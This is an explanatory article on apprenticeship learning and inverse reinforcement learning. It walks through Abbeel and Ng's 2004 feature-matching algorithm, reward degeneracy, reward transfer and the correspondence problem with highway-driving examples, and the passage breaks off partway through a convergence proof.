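# Copying the Expert's Reward: The Goal of Apprenticeship Learning and Its Limits for Learning Human Values

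## What did a robot apprentice have to learn from its expert?

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a machine learns to perform a task from an expert's demonstrations. The expert may be a human driver, or a controller that already does the job well. Some of these methods use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The machine first infers a reward function, a rule that scores each situation by how good it is for the task, and then finds its own way to collect as much of that reward as it can. It then pursues the expert's reward in the expert's place, which is what builders wanted from a robot that has to drive the car itself. Researchers later used the same technique to have machines learn what people want in order to help them, but the original aim fits that purpose badly.

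### Driving as a decision problem

Highway driving shows why someone might want to infer a reward instead of writing one down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A programmer would have to assign a weight to each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could set these weights with confidence. The reward may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a program can't use it until someone expresses it as a function of where the cars are.

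The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the car is in some state, which covers its lane, its speed and the positions of the cars nearby. The driver picks an action, such as steering left, and a new state follows with some probability, since other drivers are not fully predictable. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on how the car got there. Abbeel and Ng write the whole thing as a tuple (S, A, T, γ, D, R):

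- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T holds the transition probabilities. For each state s and action a it gives the chance of landing in each possible next state.
- D is the probability distribution of the starting state.
- R is the reward function, so R(s) is the number attached to state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further in the future.

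A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes what to do in each state, or the probability of doing each thing. Its value is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, and E is the average over all the ways traffic might develop. With γ = 0.9, a 100-point penalty for a crash ten steps ahead counts as about 35 points now.

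Most early work on inferring rewards also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each feature φ is a measurement of the state. One might equal 1 if the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and another might equal 1 when the car is in the middle lane. The weights w determine the trade-offs between features. Ignoring discounting, a driver with a weight of −0.8 on collisions and 0.1 on the middle lane would give up to eight steps in the middle lane to avoid one crash. The designer supplies the features and only the weights are unknown, so the problem is much smaller than finding out from scratch what the driver cares about.

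Given a reward, reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest value. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) describes the ordinary procedure, in which the learner acts, receives a reward, moves to a new state, and uses this experience to revise its estimate of how much reward each action will bring. If the MDP is small and fully known, dynamic programming can compute the best policy directly, without trial and error.

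### Taking the reward away

Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP with the reward function R removed from the tuple. It still includes the road, the cars, the steering and the laws of motion, but nothing marks one state as better than another. Instead of a reward, the learner gets recordings of an expert, called trajectories, which are sequences of states or of states and actions. Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the IRL problem as finding the reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour, given an MDP without reward that represents the expert's dynamics and either a set of demonstrated trajectories or the expert's policy itself.

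Finding the reward that "best explains" the expert's behaviour requires some strong assumptions. The main one is that the expert is good at the task. If a driver sits in the left lane all day, the learner can conclude that the driver values the left lane only if it can rule out that the driver is careless or lost. Adams and colleagues describe the classic assumption, that the expert follows an optimal policy for their own reward, and note that later work relaxes it. Abbeel and Ng had already assumed only that the expert tries to optimise some reward "without necessarily succeeding". The learner must usually know the transition probabilities too. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out a less obvious assumption, which is that many algorithms treat the expert's discount factor, γ, as known. A driver who cuts in sharply may care little about safety, or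 may care about it but look only two seconds ahead, and a learner with the wrong γ will confuse the two.

A robot can also learn from an expert without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning uses the expert's recordings to fit a direct mapping from states to actions, much as one would train a program to label photographs. The classic example is Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN (1989), a small neural network that turned coarse camera images into steering angles for a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains the weakness of the method. Unlike an error in labelling a photograph, a steering error changes what the learner sees next. The car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the camera records images that the expert's careful driving never produced, and further errors become more likely. If the learner errs with probability ε on the expert's own states,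 the number of mistakes over T decisions is only guaranteed to be of the order of T²ε, rather than the Tε one would hope for. In a driving video game, a cloned driver failed three or four times a lap, and more data did not fix the problem. This is a weaker argument for inferring rewards than it seems, because Bagnell also reports a fix that involves no reward. The learner drives, the teacher supplies the steering angle they would have preferred at each moment, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data. Failures then fell to nearly zero. Cloning still gives the learner only a mapping from states to actions, whereas IRL gives it a reward that it can use to judge actions the expert never took.

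Abbeel and Ng use "apprenticeship learning" for any learning from an expert, and treat "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as synonyms. Adams and colleagues instead classify methods by their goal. The goal of IRL is to infer the expert's reward, while the goal of apprenticeship learning is a policy that does what the expert does, whether or not the method infers a reward along the way. Their classification is more useful here because it distinguishes learning the expert's reward from learning to do the expert's job.

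### Russell's question and the first algorithms

Control theorists had worked on the inverse problem since a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman, under the name "inverse optimal control", which Bagnell still prefers. In machine learning, the starting point is a three-page conference paper from 1998, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked which reward function an agent is optimising. According to Adams and colleagues, he allowed three kinds of evidence: the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches the agent, and a model of the environment. He suggested directions for research but offered no algorithm. According to Arora and Doshi, one application he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour computationally, where nobody can simply write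 the reward down.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing one. Two of them need the expert's entire policy. The first handles a finite set of states with a separate reward for each, and the second handles a possibly infinite set of states with a reward built from weighted features. The third handles the more realistic case where the learner has only a finite number of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on problems much simpler than highway driving.

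They also suggested that IRL might serve apprenticeship learning, "to acquire skilled behavior", and that it might help find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The procedure is the same in both cases, but the inferred reward is used differently. An apprentice infers the driver's reward and then drives by it. A biologist who infers what a foraging bee is maximising reports the answer in a paper. That answer describes the bee, accurately or not, and nobody has to adopt the bee's reward as their own.

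Much of the work is descriptive, meaning that it models another agent's reward without adopting it. Arora and Doshi open their survey with a car merging into a busy freeway. It must reach the end of its lane before or after a particular car already in the traffic, and a model of the other driver's reward can help predict whether that driver will brake. The merging car doesn't need to adopt that reward to use the prediction. The same survey lists programs that predict the routes of taxis and the movements of pedestrians, and one that learns the preferences of guards on patrol in order to slip past them. Ramachandran and Amir, who recast IRL in terms of probability in 2007, likewise separate apprenticeship from situations where knowing the rewards is "a goal by itself", such as preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone prefers.

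So the idea of adopting the expert's reward came from one application of IRL, not from IRL itself. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng built on that application, the one that made IRL well known, with an algorithm meant to perform about as well as the expert.

### Many rewards fit one driver

In their paper, Ng and Russell also pointed out that a large set of different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. They called this difficulty degeneracy, and the field still faces it.

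A simple highway example shows that many different rewards can make the same expert's policy optimal. Suppose there are two lanes, with rewards r(right) and r(left), and no other cars. At each step the driver chooses which lane to be in next, and the expert always chooses the right lane. With discount factor γ, starting on the right is worth r(right) + γr(right) + γ²r(right) and so on. Starting on the left is worth r(left) + γr(right) + γ²r(right) and so on, since the expert moves over at once. The difference is r(right) − r(left), and the expert's policy is optimal whenever that difference is not negative. The policy is therefore optimal if the right and left lanes have rewards of 1 and 0, respectively, but also if they have rewards of 100 and 0, 1 and 0.9, or −1 and −3. It is even optimal if both rewards are 0, because every policy then earns the same total.

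The general condition has the same shape. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, gives it in matrix form. Label the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ the table under some other action a, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards, one for each state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

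(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The formula is easier to read from the right. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of values V, the discounted reward that the expert collects from each state onward. It comes from solving V = R + γP₁V, which says that the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ then compares where the expert's action leads, on average, with where action a would have led. The proof in Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lecture slides, starts from Bellman's optimality principle, on which a policy is optimal when each of its actions is the best available given what follows. The reward of the present state drops out of that comparison, because the driver gets it whichever action comes next.

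A reward of zero everywhere (R = 0) satisfies the condition whatever the expert did, because the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. This reward therefore fits a careful driver and a drunk one equally well. Recording the expert for longer does not remove the ambiguity, which remains even when the learner knows the expert's whole policy.

Among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell looked for one that makes the expert's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible. They capped the size of the rewards so that this gap cannot grow without limit, and added an adjustable penalty on large rewards, which favours simple answers with most entries at zero. Because the problem is linear, a standard linear-programming solver can solve it efficiently. But Ng and Russell themselves called these choices heuristics. On the toy highway, with each reward capped between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the method returns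 1 for the right lane and −1 for the left, whether the driver detests the left lane or barely minds it. With a large enough penalty, it returns zero for both.

How much the difference between the learned and true rewards matters depends on what the reward is for. Suppose the expert's true rewards are 1 for the right lane and 0.9 for the left, but the apprentice learns 1 and −1. On the same empty road, both stay on the right. If a slow lorry in the right lane lowers the reward there by 0.5 per step, the expert moves left, since 0.9 is more than 0.5, but the apprentice stays behind the lorry. If the goal is to describe the expert's preferences, the learned rewards are wrong even on the empty road.

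Degeneracy also makes it hard to measure how well a learner has done. Arora and Doshi reject the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best. Counting the states in which learner and expert act differently is little better, since a single wrong action at the wrong moment may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi settle on the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learner's, both measured by the expert's true reward. This difference can be zero even when the two drive differently, provided both drive optimally. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, so it can be used only on test problems where a researcher wrote the reward.

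## Why was the learner meant to take over the expert's reward?

Abbeel and Ng conceded that their method might never find the driver's own reward, but they still proposed that a machine should infer some reward from the driver and then drive by it. They argued that people can drive well but can't write down how they trade one thing off against another, and that copying a recorded path fails in new traffic. They also argued that a reward is the best description of a task, and that success should be measured by the expert's own reward. Their conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that expert and learner are interchangeable.

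### The case for learning a reward

The usual alternative was for an engineer to guess the reward's weights, watch what the robot did, and adjust them until the behaviour looked right. After talking to engineers in industry and working on several robots themselves, Abbeel and Ng believed that this labour was a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. They based this on experience rather than measurement, but their comparison with human teaching is persuasive. Someone teaching a young adult to drive doesn't recite a table of weights, because it is easier to drive and let the learner watch. Demonstration spares the engineer only part of the work, though, because somebody still has to choose the features, as Abbeel and Ng did for all fifteen in their driving simulator.

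The simplest way to use a demonstration is to repeat it. Abbeel and Ng cite a 1997 experiment in which Atkeson and Schaal had a robot arm follow a demonstrated path, using a reward that penalised the square of the distance from the path. This works when the task is to follow a set path. But on a highway, the traffic is different each time. If the recorded car moves left after forty seconds, and today there is a van in the left lane at that moment, a car that copies the recording exactly will hit the van.

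That argument rules out copying a path but not copying a policy, since a behavioural clone takes the van as part of its input and may well steer around it. Abbeel and Ng needed a different argument against cloning. They write that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", so it "seems natural" to learn the reward rather than the policy.

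One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments illustrates the claim about succinctness. The learner moves around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, and the reward depends only on which of 64 large blocks a square belongs to. A policy has to name a direction for each of the 16,384 squares, while the reward needs only 64 numbers, about nine in ten of which are zero. Abbeel and Ng also point to biomechanics, where researchers had explained the complicated limb movements of primates by a simple aim, minimising jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Researchers had mostly constructed such rewards by hand, so these cases show that a short reward can explain complex behaviour, but not that a machine can find one.

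Robustness and transferability are harder to establish. Abbeel and Ng themselves call the claim a "presupposition", and they did not test it. In both of their experiments the learner acted in the same simulated world as the expert, so their results don't show how a learned reward would do in a different one.

Then there is the measure of success. Write R* for the expert's true reward, V*(π) for the value of a policy π under that reward, π_E for the expert's policy and π̃ for the learner's. Abbeel and Ng want a learner for which

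V*(π̃) ≥ V*(π_E) − ε

where ε is a small number that the designer picks. By the expert's own standards, in other words, the learner should do nearly as well as the expert or better. If nobody can write down what good driving is, there is no independent score sheet, and the standards of someone who drives well are a sensible substitute. They are also the only standards that count. Suppose a driver cares more about getting to work on time than about a smooth ride. A learner that brakes more gently than she does but arrives late has done worse, whatever a passenger might think of it.

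### One car and two possible drivers

The argument so far shows that the expert's reward is worth knowing and that it sets the standard. It doesn't yet show that the learner should act on that reward. That conclusion follows only if a reward that suits the expert also suits the learner.

Abbeel and Ng define the learner's situation to be the same as the expert's. They set up one decision problem without a reward, the MDP\R. The expert's recordings come from this problem, and the learner then solves it with an inferred reward added. Both have the same steering, traffic and starting conditions, and the learner discounts the future at the same rate that Abbeel and Ng use to score the expert.

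Each feature is a function of the state alone, and the state describes the vehicle and its surroundings, so the reward doesn't depend on who is driving. If a person and a program steer the car through the same sequence of states, they earn the same total, which is why the inequality above can compare them. The program can therefore use the driver's weights unchanged, because they don't refer to the driver.

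Arora and Doshi later made the condition explicit, writing that a learner can use the inferred reward "as is" if it shares the expert's environment and goals. A robot built to do a driver's job shares the driver's goals in the relevant sense. An observer meant only to predict or help the driver may have quite different goals, even in the same environment.

### When bodies or abilities differ

Roboticists who studied imitation could not assume that learner and teacher were interchangeable, because the robots rarely had bodies like their teachers'. In *The Correspondence Problem*, named after this difficulty, Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002) pointed out that anyone who calls one agent's behaviour a copy of another's relies on some mapping between the two. Even between two people, more than one mapping is possible. When a demonstrator raises her left arm, a person facing her might raise the left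 arm too, which seems the obvious match, or the right arm, as a mirror would show it.

When the learner's body is less like the teacher's, somebody has to work out which movements correspond. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* describes Louis Herman's tests of dolphins that imitate people. When the human waved her forearms, the dolphin wiggled its pectoral fins, and when she raised her legs out of the water, it raised its tail. A robot with fewer joints than a human arm has a similar problem, and a robot without legs has nothing to match to the teacher's legs.

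Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also give a formal condition for a valid correspondence. A correspondence pairs the two agents' states and their sequences of actions. It is valid if, whenever the agents start in paired states and carry out paired actions, they end in paired states. Abbeel and Ng's set-up meets this condition trivially, because every state and action is paired with itself and both drivers face the same transition probabilities, so the same action has the same consequences for each. Since their set-up assumes a valid correspondence, they never had to solve the correspondence problem.

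A reward can make it easier to learn from an expert with a different body. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, working with Aris Alissandrakis, simulated chess pieces that imitate one another. A knight that tries to copy a queen's zig-zag of three moves can't reproduce the path, because a knight doesn't move in straight lines. How well it does depends on what the experimenter counts as a match. If only the final square counts, the knight may succeed completely by a different route. A reward that scores states and ignores movements likewise leaves a learner with a different body free to reach the expert's result in its own way, which a cloned policy does not.

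However, the learner first has to infer that reward from the expert's behaviour, which reflects the expert's abilities as well as aims. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this problem in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a blog post that compares the 2004 algorithm with his own proposal. He notes that Abbeel and Ng assume the program can optimise any weighted sum of the features as well as the human can. In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program cannot learn to do. The algorithm picks a reward on which the human beats everything the program has tried so far, and a reward for collecting stars fits perfectly because only the human collects them. The program then trains to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as high as the human.

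The human's real goal was points, which would have been a good goal for the program too. The method failed because it attributed the whole difference between the two players to the human's goals, when part of it came from skill. Christiano's remedy is for the human to look at the learned reward and stop collecting stars, so that the demonstrations contain only what the program can match. The two players are then interchangeable again, but only because the human has changed how they play, and Christiano concedes that in harder cases a person may struggle to play the way a machine does.

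### "Personal happiness"

Abbeel and Ng suggest in their first footnote that drivers are really maximising "personal happiness", and they treat the difficulty as a practical modelling problem. But no function of the positions of the cars can capture a driver's happiness, because it also depends on whether she is late, whether a child is crying in the back, and whether she likes driving. The cars around her may be in exactly the same positions on a day when she is cheerful and a day when she is miserable, and the function has to return the same number both times. Better weights or more features of the same states would not change this.

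If the reward included happiness, the two drivers would also no longer be interchangeable. If she enjoys overtaking because she is the one doing it, the enjoyment disappears when the program drives, even though the car goes through the same states. The word "personal" also leaves open whose happiness a program should pursue if it took over such a reward. It might try to make the driver happy, or it might seek some counterpart of happiness of its own, as a badly designed household robot might learn from its owner to want coffee. This question doesn't come up with collisions and lanes, because a collision is the same event whoever is driving.

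What Abbeel and Ng's learner adopts is much narrower than happiness. It is a model of one task, a list of weights on measurements of a car. They do allow for a gap between that model and the expert's true reward, which they write as

R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + ε(s)

Here w*·φ(s) is the weighted sum of the features, and ε(s) is whatever the features miss in state s. These misses can increase the learner's shortfall relative to the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest of them. Missing a mild dislike of tunnels adds little to the shortfall, but if the features cover lanes and other cars and omit the pedestrian on the crossing, the miss is enormous and makes the guarantee very weak. The formula covers only what depends on the state, so it leaves out the crying child.

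Taking over the driver's reward was a reasonable aim in large part because that reward is so narrow. The apprentice acquires her preference for the right-hand lane and none of her ambitions or attachments. But this narrowness also limits what her weights can be used for. With an injured passenger on board, she would accept more lane changes and smaller gaps, and weights inferred from an ordinary commute don't reflect that. The weights summarise how she balanced a few considerations on the kind of trip that was recorded, so it would be a mistake to call them her values.

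### When does a learned reward transfer?

Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that a reward transfers to a changed environment better than a policy does. If the steering becomes noisier, a learned policy may be useless, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward stays the same, so the learner can use it to plan again under the new conditions. If new states appear, the learner can extend the reward to cover them.

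This argument is sound for the true reward, but the learner has only an inferred one, and many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose the expert drives a small hatchback and always keeps two car lengths behind the car in front. She might do so because she strongly dislikes collisions, slightly dislikes falling behind, and finds that two lengths is the best compromise for her brakes. A learner could instead infer that she likes gaps of two car lengths. Both rewards lead to identical behaviour in the hatchback, but not in a loaded lorry, which takes much longer to stop. There, a learner with the first reward would work out that it needs a longer gap, while a learner with the second would stay two lengths behind and eventually crash.

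The dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities T, changed between the hatchback and the lorry. One possible remedy is to watch the same expert drive the lorry. She will leave a longer gap, so a liking for two lengths will no longer explain her driving.

Learned rewards do not automatically transfer when the dynamics change. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm to recover rewards that do, and reported that it did far better than earlier methods when the environment changed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proved that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics. For transfer to any dynamics, their guarantee requires at least two experts whose dynamics differ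 sufficiently. Their results concern experts who favour better actions but do not always take the best one. This randomness makes a reward easier to identify because it shows how much worse the other actions are.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, which shared one true reward but differed in their dynamics. Each learner received 100 expert demonstrations from a training set of ten worlds. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 new worlds and recorded its worst shortfall, measured by the expert's true reward. In the "uniform" training sets, a reward learned in any one world transfers poorly to each of the others. In the "arbitrary" sets, rewards transfer well between some pairs of worlds and poorly between others.

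| What the learner took from the demonstrations | Shortfall ×100, uniform set | Shortfall ×100, arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| A reward, from one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| A cloned policy, from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy trained to cope with varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| A reward, from all ten worlds in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| A reward, from worlds chosen to be informative | 2.86 | 12.63 |

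The top two rows go against the 2004 presupposition. The clone did better than the learner with a reward, even though the learner could plan afresh for every test world and the clone repeated a single policy everywhere. This is probably because planning exploits errors in the reward. The parts of the reward that the demonstrations left undetermined had no effect in the training world, but they can determine what the learner does in a new one.

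The results lower down the table support the presupposition, but only under some conditions. In the uniform sets, rewards inferred from several worlds clearly beat the clone. In the arbitrary sets, rotating through all ten worlds barely improved on the clone (19.59 against 20.01), and the learner did substantially better only when it chose where to watch the expert. Villin and colleagues had it pick the world expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that were still uncertain. In a separate test with mazes, the learner often picked ones in which walls cut off every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

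These worlds are harder than a highway in one important respect, because their features only single out states and actions and so give the learner no hint about which differences are likely to matter. A designer who supplies a feature for collisions has already given the learner information that applies in both a hatchback and a lorry. Much of the transfer that people expect from a learned reward may come from such features and not from the learning. But the designer has to choose them well. Abbeel and Ng's simulator had features for the distance to the nearest car, and from these a learner could conclude that the expert prefers a particular gap for its own sake, when the expert keeps that gap because it is safe.

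Expectations for reward transfer have fallen. In 2018, Arora and Doshi wrote that small changes to the environment do not affect the transferability of a reward. *ConTraIRL*, which Doshi wrote with Gui and Banerjee in 2026, opens by calling reward transfer unreliable when a learner meets new combinations of dynamics and goals. Their method learns separate representations of the dynamics and the goal so that the learner can recombine them. In simulated control tasks, it transferred better than earlier methods, with limited supervision in the new setting.

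So the claim that a reward is the most transferable definition of a task holds for the expert's true reward, but it holds for a learned reward only when the demonstrations or the features have ruled out the wrong alternatives. The 2004 apprentice did not need a transferable reward, because it was meant to drive the expert's car on the expert's roads, where a reward for keeping gaps of two car lengths and a penalty for collisions produce the same driving. It only needed a reward that led to good driving there, whether or not the expert would have recognised it as her own.

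## How can a learner match an expert without finding the expert's reward?

Many rewards fit the same driving, so a learner can't be sure of finding the expert driver's own. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm instead trains the learner to match how much of each feature the expert collects, which the learner can measure. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, a learner that collects the same amounts earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are. The algorithm infers rewards only to move the learner towards the expert's amounts, and its guarantee holds even if none of those rewards is the expert's.

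### From rewards to feature totals

Take a reward of the form w·φ(s), the weighted sum of the features. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the average:

V(π) = w · E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ] = w · μ(π)

The list μ(π) has one number for each feature, the average discounted total of that feature that the policy collects. Abbeel and Ng call these numbers feature expectations. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire called the name a somewhat misleading abbreviation because it leaves out that the values are cumulative and discounted.

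The learner estimates the expert's list, μ_E, by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trip and averaging the totals. This requires only the states the car went through, while behavioural cloning also requires the steering.

Now suppose that the learner has found a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1. For any such weights,

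|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for straight-line length. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second step holds because w has a length of at most 1 and the two lists are at most ε apart. The bound ε holds for every allowed w, so the learner doesn't have to know the true one.

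Conversely, if the two lists differ, some reward scores the two drivers differently, namely one whose weights point along the difference. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) therefore describes matching as necessary and sufficient for equal performance when the reward is linear in the features. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the method as a reformulation of the IRL problem, in which the learner matches the expert's feature expectations instead of recovering the true weights.

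### The loop

Knowing the target doesn't tell the learner how to reach it. Reinforcement learning can find the best policy for a given reward, but it has no direct way to find a policy with given feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng bridge the gap with a loop, which they call the max-margin method:

1. Pick any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, on which the expert beats every policy found so far by as much as possible. The margin t is the expert's lead over the best of those policies.
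3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under these weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, if μ₀, μ₁ and so on are the feature expectations of the policies found so far, step 2 computes

t = max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of the smallest w·(μ_E − μⱼ)

Step 2 is inverse reinforcement learning. Like Ng and Russell's method, it looks for a reward of limited size that puts the widest possible gap between the expert and other policies. But the expert only has to beat the policies already in the collection, so a policy the learner hasn't tried may do better than the expert under the same weights.

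A three-lane road illustrates the loop. Suppose there are two features, one for being in the right lane and one for being in the middle. Multiplying each feature expectation by 1 − γ turns it into a share of the trip, with later moments counting for less. The expert's shares are (0.6, 0.4), or 60% of the trip in the right lane and 40% in the middle. The learner has three policies: O stays in the left lane, with shares (0, 0); P stays in the right lane, with shares (1, 0); and Q stays in the middle lane, with shares (0, 1). The learner starts from O.

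| Round | Collection so far | Weights (right, middle) | Margin | Best policy under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.72 | P |
| 2 | O, P | (0, 1) | 0.4 | Q |
| 3 | O, P, Q | none put the expert ahead | 0 | the loop stops |

In round 1, the expert is compared only with O, which scores 0 under any weights, so her lead is w·(0.6, 0.4). This lead is largest when the weights point in the same direction as her shares. Dividing (0.6, 0.4) by its length, 0.72, gives the weights (0.83, 0.55). P scores 0.83 under these weights and Q scores 0.55, so reinforcement learning returns P.

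In round 2, she has to beat P as well. Any positive weight on the right lane helps P more than it helps her, and any negative weight there cuts her lead over O. The best weights are therefore (0, 1), which ignore the right lane. With them she leads both policies by 0.4, and reinforcement learning returns Q.

By round 3, she would need a larger weight on the middle lane to beat P and a larger weight on the right lane to beat Q. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the margin is zero.

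Suppose her true weights were (0.5, 0.5), so she only wants to avoid the left lane and likes the other two equally. The learner never trained on that reward. It trained first on a reward that favours the right lane by three to two, and then on one that gives the right lane no credit. In round 3, a solver might return (0.5, 0.5), because any pair of equal positive weights reaches the best possible margin of zero. But weights of zero also reach that margin, and the loop stops before training on either.

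Neither of the rewards the learner used even explains her driving, since someone who held either one would drive differently. Under the first she scores 0.72 and P scores 0.83. Under the second she scores 0.4 and Q scores 1. The reward found in each round only separates the demonstrator from the learner's current attempt. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) notes that, throughout this family of methods, this reward is neither the true one nor one that rationalises the demonstrator.

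### Which policy does the learner use?

The last policy in the collection isn't necessarily the best imitation. Q lies 0.85 from the expert's shares, further than O, the policy the learner started with.

Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. The automatic way is to mix the policies. A solver finds the weighted average of their feature expectations that is closest to the expert's. Here the weights are 60% for P and 40% for Q, which gives exactly (0.6, 0.4). Before each trip, the learner picks P or Q at random, using these weights as probabilities, and follows it for the whole trip.

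That mixture matches the expert only on average. Suppose she drives in the right lane and moves to the middle whenever she has to pass a lorry. The learner never changes lanes, and stays in the right lane on six trips out of ten. If no feature records collisions, it can hit every lorry in that lane and still match her averages exactly. Even with the right features, the learner's results can vary far more from trip to trip than hers. If only the right lane counted, she would score 0.6 on every trip, while the learner would score 1 on some and 0 on others. For this reason, *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets the stricter goal of matching the expert's whole distribution of total rewards, and sketches how to do so when the reward is an unknown weighting of known features.

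Abbeel and Ng suggest another way to finish, in which the designer tests the policies in the collection and picks one with acceptable performance. When the loop stops, for every allowed reward, at least one policy in the collection scores within ε of the expert. With k features, any mixture of these policies has the same feature expectations as some mixture of at most k + 1 of them, so with 15 features the designer needs to test at most 16.

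Inspection gives a single, consistent policy, but the guarantee now depends on the designer's judgement. If only the right lane counts, P scores 1 and Q scores 0, and both are in the collection. The collection is guaranteed to contain a good policy, but the mathematics doesn't identify which one it is, so the designer has to recognise good driving on sight. This is reasonable to ask of someone who can drive but can't write down the weights, though part of the information about the reward then comes from the designer and not from the demonstrations.

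Ziebart and colleagues objected to the mixtures. Many policies can have the same feature expectations, and so can many mixtures when the expert is imperfect. Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over routes that has the highest entropy while still matching the expert's feature expectations, so it favors no route more than the matching requires. The probability of a route is then proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so routes with equal rewards are equally likely and routes with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. The result is a single policy with some randomness in it, so the learner doesn't have to draw a policy from a mixture at the start of the trip.

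They tested the method's predictions using more than 100,000 miles of GPS recordings from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The weights serve the same purpose as in 2004. At each step, the algorithm adjusts them in proportion to the difference between the drivers' feature totals and the model's, until the totals match.

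### The projection version

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs no special solver for step 2. The learner keeps a single running point, which represents a mixture of the policies found so far. The weights for the next round are the vector from that point to the expert's feature expectations. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, and the learner then moves the running point in a straight line toward the new policy's feature expectations until it is as close as possible to the expert's. The loop stops when the remaining distance is at most ε.

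On the three-lane road, the first two rounds go as before, with distances of 0.72 and 0.40. The third round differs because the mixture behind the running point is still 28% O, which leaves the point at (0.42, 0.29), 0.21 from the expert. The max-margin version can drop O completely then because it reweights all the policies together, but the projection version can only dilute O by returning to P and Q in turn. After another round, its distance is 0.17.

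This version performs better than the toy road suggests. On the 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng found that both versions approached the expert's performance at similar rates, with the projection version slightly ahead.

### The two guarantees

The first theorem says that the loop ends. With k features, and with the expert's feature expectations known exactly, either version stops after at most

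n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(…) means "at most a constant times this". The proof follows the running point. The arrow from it to the expert defines the next reward, and the best policy for that reward scores at least as well as the expert does. So the new policy lies at least as far along the arrow as the expert, and moving towards it always closes some of the distance. As long as the distance exceeds ε, each round multiplies it by at most √(k / (k + (1−γ)²ε²)).

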